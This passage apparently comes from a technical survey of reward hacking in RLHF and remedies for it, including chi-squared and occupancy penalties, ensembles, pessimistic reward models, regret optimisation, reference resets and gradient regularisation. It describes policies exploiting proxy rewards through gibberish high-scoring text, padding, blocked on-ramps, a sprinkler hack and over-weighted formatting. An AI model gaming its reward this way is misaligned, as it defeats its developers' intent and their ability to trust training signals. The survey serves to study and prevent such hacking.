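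A reward model that is right on average at every level of quality is not enough to prevent reward hacking, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In their example, the true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is therefore exactly right about excellent and terrible responses, and right on average about mediocre ones.

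A proxy score above 10 could come from a true reward above 10, with a probability of about $10^{-23}$, or from a mediocre response with a large error, with a probability of about one in a million. Almost all responses above this threshold are therefore mediocre, and their average true reward is about 0.6. If the error were independent of the true reward, that average would be about 2 and would keep rising with the threshold. In the counterexample it can never rise much above 1. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0 as the threshold rises, but direct calculation gives 1, because a mediocre response with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass the threshold. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the average true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the same limit.

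### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy.

The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but do not prove it, and 16,000 samples give little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000.

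The researchers therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high scores, using a method developed for attacks on language models. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02 (the paper prints 0.02571, but its inputs give 0.019). If the scores are normally distributed, the best policy at that divergence would raise the average score by about 5 standard deviations, far more than this exploit does.

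The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so a better search might find larger scores. A model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues reply that a distribution can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. They expect the risk to grow if future rewards come from real-world outcomes, which are often heavy-tailed.

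If current reward models are light-tailed, catastrophic Goodhart does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward are not independent. Features that produce a large positive error may also make a response worse, as padding does. Kwa and colleagues also mention that a stronger search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

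### A divergence that charges more for rare responses

A different divergence would remove some of these problems. Let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which the policy has changed a response's probability. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of $w$ over the policy's responses, while χ² averages $w$ itself. A response that becomes a million times more probable therefore counts as about 14 in the KL average and as a million in the χ² average.

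The χ² divergence limits how far the average error can move. Let $\bar e$ be the average error under the reference and $s_e$ its standard deviation there. Since $w$ averages 1 under the reference,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\bar e=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Hence

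$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\bar e\;\le\;s_e\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The bound needs only a finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors. The $t^{-3}$ distribution has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a χ² divergence of 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87. The policy that moves 1% of the probability above 1,000 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000 and a KL divergence of 0.15. For the policy that moves 0.01% above 100,000, the χ² divergence rises to about 10 million, while the KL divergence falls to 0.0024.

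To see what this does to a policy, replace the KL penalty with $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\chi^2$, where $\lambda$ is a new coefficient. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{r(y)-m}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $m$ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score, not exponentially. In the earlier example, the ordinary answer scored 1, the better answer 2 and a one-in-a-million gibberish exploit 10.

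| Penalty | Ordinary | Better | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta=0.5$ | 1.3% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| χ², $\lambda=0.5$ | 72% | 28% | 0.002% |
| χ², $\lambda=0.1$ | 0% | 100% | 0.009% |

Unlike the KL penalty, the χ² penalty can make the better answer the most common one, and the exploit takes over only when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.00002. But this advantage depends on the exploit being rare under the reference. If the reference produced the exploit 1% of the time, with the added probability taken from the ordinary answer, the χ² policy at $\lambda=0.1$ would produce it 82% of the time.

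### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the χ² divergence to say when optimising a proxy is safe. Designers pick proxies that track the goal under ordinary behaviour, so their definition of a proxy requires it to correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference. They define *reward hacking* as when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it excludes a policy that exploits errors in the proxy but does no worse than the reference.

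One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy optimised for speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so the cars already on the motorway drive fast while the others wait indefinitely.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on true reward, which follows from the χ² bound in a few steps. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy is then $\kappa$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times a leftover term, which has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. The χ² bound limits the rise in the leftover term's average to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.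 Whatever remains of the proxy's gain must come from true reward, so

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the correlation is 0.8, the χ² divergence is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, then the true reward has risen by at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8$, or about 0.38 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the lower bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement. Unlike the KL argument, this one accounts for hacks that are common in the reference, because they lower the correlation. It also does not require errors to be independent of quality.

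The guarantee is useful only very close to the reference. The χ² divergence is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, so at 10 nats it is at least 22,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy must then rise by at least 89 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement. The theorem is a reason to prefer χ², but it does not guarantee improvement at the divergences common in RLHF.

In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They trained five policies for each setting, tried a range of coefficients, and reported the coefficient with the best median true reward.

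| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, before RL | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The advantage of χ² over KL was 0.13, which is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment does not show that χ² gives better policies. But the χ² results varied less between runs and stayed good over a wider range of coefficients. This could matter more in practice because developers, unlike the researchers, cannot use the true reward to choose the best coefficient.

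Huang and colleagues also proposed χ² regularisation in 2024, for learning directly from preference data. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the Huang method as similar to DPO and the work as mainly theoretical. DPO's score for a response grows with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but under a χ² penalty the score grows with the ratio itself. When a response is already far more probable than under the reference policy, the policy can therefore match a given difference in reward with a much smaller change in that response's probability than under DPO.

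### Similar choices, different outcomes

Laidlaw and colleagues found larger differences when they changed what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares action distributions, meaning the choices the two policies would make in the same situation. Their alternative compares *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In their analysis, the two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ greatly when an agent acts many times and each action affects what happens next.

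Their clearest example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less than the reference does each time. Its choices remain close to the reference's, but the shortfalls accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures directly penalizes the unusual glucose levels.

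The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) for this task and three others. In one of the others, the agent controls lockdowns during a simulated pandemic. In another, a robot on a small grid should water tomatoes but can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
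|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 |
| χ², occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |

On the glucose and pandemic tasks, occupancy penalties clearly improved on the reference policy with either KL or χ² divergence, while action-distribution penalties showed no clear improvement with either. Switching from KL to χ² usually made less difference than switching from action distributions to occupancy, except on the tomato task.

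Occupancy measures are harder to use because their divergence can't be calculated directly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish situations the policy reaches from those the reference reaches, and used its output to estimate the penalty. They expect the choice of penalty to become important for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, but their RLHF experiment involved only single responses.

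## Other restraints, better rewards, and training without the penalty

Penalties based on KL, χ² or occupancy measures all leave the reward model's mistakes in place. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object to KL control for this reason in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that keeping the policy close to the reference limits the damage from maximising a faulty score but "does not repair the proxy itself". They call KL control a last-resort hedge and say developers should correct the reward instead.

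The earlier example of a gibberish exploit supports them, because no value of $\beta$ could make the better answer the most common until someone corrected the exploit's score.

Even a corrected reward model has learned from a finite set of comparisons, so it still has errors, and the policy will learn to exploit those too. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, every method could deteriorate once the policy had drifted too far from its starting point. Their method also uses the KL divergence to determine how much to distrust the reward model. A better reward may need less restraint, but measuring how much less requires training on it both with and without a KL penalty, and few papers report both.

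### Asking several reward models

Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random seeds, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. One way to combine the scores is

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-u\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the individual scores $r_i$ and $u$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Simpler versions use the average alone or the lowest score.

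Suppose five reward models all give an ordinary answer a score of 1, and give a strange one 6, 5, 1, 0 and −2. The strange answer has a higher average, 2, but its variance is 9.2. With $u=0.5$ its combined score is −2.6, below the ordinary answer's 1, so training favors the ordinary answer. A padded answer that all five models score at 2 would keep its full score, because its scores don't vary.

The main weakness of ensembles is that models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same biases, and a shared bias produces no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues put their conclusion in the title of their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, but their best results with PPO combined an ensemble with a small KL penalty.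 The KL penalty complements an ensemble because it also applies to unusual text that every reward model overrates.

### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

The theory of learning from comparisons recommends pessimism, which means scoring a response by its worst plausible value. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build this into the reward model with a second stage of training. After fitting the model in the usual way, they fine-tune it to minimise

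$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]+b\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the best-of-$n$ policy that uses $r$ itself to choose, $\mathcal{L}$ is the pairwise loss on the comparisons, and $b$ is a weight. Each training step draws 64 responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model, takes the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to the score of the reference's response. The pairwise loss rises if a reduction contradicts people's choices, so training lowers high scores only where the comparisons don't support them.

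The earlier example of quality and length shows how far this can go. Labellers saw only responses with $q=l$, so every score of the form $wq+(1-w)l$ fits their choices equally well. Suppose that the responses the program now draws vary independently in quality and length, with normal distributions, and that length has twice the standard deviation. The advantage of the best of $n$ responses is then proportional to

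$$\sqrt{w^2+4(1-w)^2},$$

which is smallest at $w=0.8$. Pessimistic training would change the reward from $0.5q+0.5l$ to $0.8q+0.2l$. Ten units of padding would then add 2 points and not 5. The true reward would still fall by 5, so the error is smaller but points the same way.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a policy and a reward model with 1 billion parameters each. They ran PPO on both the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, with and without a KL penalty, which is the comparison needed to answer the objection. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compared the summaries with human-written ones.

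| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The initial supervised model won 25.6% of the time. Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward made the win rate much lower than that, while training on the pessimistic reward made it much higher. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward did well at a KL divergence of 114 nats, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by 4.8 points, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of too much caution.

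However, the best pessimistic run beat the standard recipe by only 0.6 points. The advantage was larger on a second task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A language model supplied both the preference labels and the true reward for that task. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

The theory behind the method also does not cover a PPO policy that has moved 114 nats. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ sampling on the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-$n$ sampling on any other reward, provided that the comparisons cover the responses it selects. Best-of-64 sampling stays within 3.2 nats of the model that produces the samples, so the second stage looks for overrated responses only near that model. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear in only about one of every 16,000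 batches of 64, so training would rarely lower its score.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A more formal kind of pessimism trains the policy against the worst case in a set of possible true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) does this within Laidlaw and colleagues' framework, in which the proxy has a known correlation $\kappa$ with the true reward under the reference policy. The set contains every reward function with that correlation.

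The worst case has an exact formula. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference, and let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward. The true reward is $\kappa$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times a leftover term that has no correlation with the proxy. Raising the proxy's average by $g$ already accounts for $g^2$ of the χ² divergence, so only the remainder can move the leftover term. Hence

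$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\kappa g-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The algorithm maximises the right side. With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, it guarantees a true gain of 0.46 standard deviations, where Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guaranteed 0.38. But the two bounds become positive at the same point, when

$$g=\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

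The robust version therefore promises more improvement without extending the range in which it can promise any.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five settings as Laidlaw and colleagues. One was RLHF, with a proxy reward based on a language model with 70 million parameters and a true reward based on one with 8 billion. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy measures, which is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues trained for the worst case. True rewards were broadly competitive. In the RLHF setting, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with a KL penalty.

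Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues' original method updated the second network, which estimates the penalty, too few times. Policies therefore still visited situations that the reference never reaches, and training the network longer reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues also chose $\kappa$ by the worst-case reward, which developers can compute without knowing the true reward.

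Preparing for the worst case can make a policy too cautious, so Wang and colleagues propose minimising *regret* instead. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. Suppose two responses have proxy scores of 2 and 1.5, and the true scores may differ from these by up to 1 in total.

- To maximise its worst-case reward, the policy must assume that the error lowers the score of whichever response it uses most. The best defence is to use each half the time.
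- If the policy always gives the first response, its regret is at most 0.5, because the second might really be worth 2.5. Giving the first response 75% of the time reduces the worst-case regret to 0.375. An even split would raise it to 0.75, because the first might really be worth 3.

Minimising regret therefore keeps more of the information in the proxy's ranking. In training, it works as a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives. The bonus grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference.

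Wang and colleagues prove that minimising regret does at least as well as maximising the worst case whenever the proxy ranks all responses correctly. This is a weak reason to prefer minimising regret, because with a correct ranking the best policy gives the top-ranked response and needs no hedge. Reward hacking happens when the proxy ranks a bad response above a good one, and the theorem does not cover that case.

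### Restraints based on what the reward model has seen

The KL penalty penalises any departure from the reference policy, even towards text that the reward model can score reliably. Behaviour-supported regularisation, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, estimates which responses the reward model's training data could plausibly have contained and tries to penalise only the others. The policy may freely change the probabilities of the plausible responses.

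InfoRM, from Miao and colleagues, trains the reward model with an information-theoretic objective that favours a compressed representation of each response, keeping only what helps predict people's choices. In October 2025 they added a penalty on responses whose representations lie far from those of the supervised model's responses. A rare synonym could then incur almost no penalty even if it were improbable under the reference model. This penalty can work only if hacked responses have unusual representations, and a hack that the supervised model already produces may not.

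Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods, using InfoRM's reward model without the later restraint. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's public preference data. A larger reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the highest gold score each method reached, as a gain over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

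| Method | Peak gold gain | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Behaviour-supported | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |

Every remedy except the regret method did worse than plain PPO. But the researchers tested only one small policy and used their own versions of the competing methods. They also used the gold model to calibrate and tune the regret method, which a developer could not do.

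The peak is also an incomplete measure, because a remedy that slows the decline after the peak would help a developer who stops training late but would not improve its result in this table. No run used a KL penalty, so the comparison does not show whether any of these methods, including the regret method, would outperform one.

### Moving the reference

Developers can keep the KL penalty but change its reference model. In a *reference reset*, the current policy becomes the new reference after a set number of training steps, and the penalty starts again from zero.

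In theory, using each round's policy as the reference for the next should be equivalent to weakening the penalty. The best policy for the first round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Using it as the reference for a second round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, giving $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds, the result is the best policy for a single round with coefficient $\beta/i$.

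Ackermann and colleagues found that real training does not behave this way. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the preference labels and evaluated the results. The table shows how often each model's summary beat the reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
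| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped substantially in three of the four cases. For the smallest Pythia model, the researchers also tried a range of $\beta$ values with a fixed reference, and none worked as well as the resets.

This fits poorly with the view of the KL penalty as insurance. On that view, it would be better to move the reference towards responses that people had recently judged, but here the reference moved without any new judgments. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to what happens between resets. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient grows. Once the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses. The next round then starts from a policy for which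 the scores are more reliable.

The measurements fit this account but do not establish that smaller gradients cause the improvement. Resets also require many more training steps, and they did not clearly help DPO, which has no separate reward model.

### Penalising steep gradients

To act on the gradient directly, Ackermann and colleagues removed the KL penalty and maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\gamma\,\big\lVert\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big\rVert^2,$$

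where the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this *gradient regularisation*. It puts no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference.

The method assumes that many hacks sit on narrow peaks of the reward model's score. For example, a few extra brackets might raise a wrong answer's score from 1 to 5 while hardly changing its quality. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but a narrow peak has steep sides, so the penalty discourages the policy from climbing it.

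For each update, the program computes the usual gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to reach a flatter region. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

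The main test was the experiment on general instructions described earlier, in which GPT-4.1-Nano judged the win rates. With all its conditions, the results were:

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

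With each restraint tuned separately for each model size, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 points on the two smaller models and by 6.4 points on the largest. Resets beat the KL penalty only on the smallest model, by half a point.

The ranking also depends on the reward model. The researchers repeated the process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with newly trained starting models and reward models. Gradient regularisation had a clear advantage when the reward model was weak. Resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model, where there was less to hack.

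The evidence for gradient regularisation is stronger on school mathematics. When a language model judged the answers, gradient regularisation reached 41.0% accuracy with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and 67.8% with the 1.5-billion one, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. When a rule checked the answers, gradient regularisation reached 56.2% and 75.7%, higher than training with no restraint, whereas the KL penalty lowered accuracy. Gradient regularisation can therefore apparently protect against a bad reward without lowering accuracy when the reward is good.

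Its theoretical support is weaker. The proof assumes that actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, and that similar actions have similar true rewards. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method might favour broad, flat regions where the reward model is wrong, although they did not observe this. A bias towards length could create such a region, because the score rises gently over a wide range of answers. Reinforcement learning reaches smooth errors like this most easily, so the most needed experiments are on reward models with a known smooth bias.

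### Why some reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Some developers use neither a KL penalty nor a replacement for it. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained reasoning models with plain PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL term, and performance kept improving. *DAPO* (2025), by Yu and colleagues, removes the term from a GRPO-style recipe for long chains of reasoning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of openly released models, also removed it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

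The first reason to train without the penalty is that a rule-based checker makes far fewer mistakes than a learned reward model. The penalty therefore has fewer errors to protect against, but it still somewhat reduces the reward the policy earns.

The second is distance, which accumulates quickly in long responses. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning that shifts by only 0.01 nats per token ends up 100 nats from the reference. If the penalty adds up over tokens and $\beta$ is 0.01, the policy loses one point of reward, as much as a typical checker gives for a correct answer. Yu and colleagues argue that developers need not suppress a large divergence when it supports better reasoning.

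These recipes show that a language model can keep improving under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They also weaken the argument that the penalty is always part of the goal, at least for problems where people want only one correct answer. But they provide little evidence about learned rewards, because they changed both the reward and the restraint. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty and kept an ordinary learned reward, the win rate fell from 40.2% to 7.2%.

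Replacing the reward model with a verifier or a language-model judge does not always prevent reward hacking either. In experiments described earlier, policies hacked both a faulty verifier and a judge that could see the correct solution.

A reward that adds up several accurate checks can still overvalue one of them. In the rule-based experiments on school mathematics, the policy earned some reward for a correct answer and some for using the required format, and the total gave too much weight to the format. Without any restraint, the smaller policy concentrated on the format, which was easier to learn, and its accuracy suffered. With gradient regularisation, it formatted its answers slightly worse but got more of them right.

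A similar decline had a different cause. On harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, the unrestrained policy improved for 250 steps. By step 1,000, its accuracy on the hardest group of questions had fallen from 15.2% to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest group had risen from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The rule scored every answer correctly, so the decline is better described as a failure of training than as a form of reward hacking, as Ackermann and colleagues call it. A restraint can evidently help with such failures too, which may be why the developers of Kimi, another family of reasoning models, kept the KL penalty in 2025 to keep training stable.

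Whether published training methods use the KL penalty therefore depends mostly on the kind of reward, as Lambert describes. Developers usually train a single model on both human preferences and checkable problems, which is one reason to vary the penalty by domain, as DeepSeek did with V3.2.
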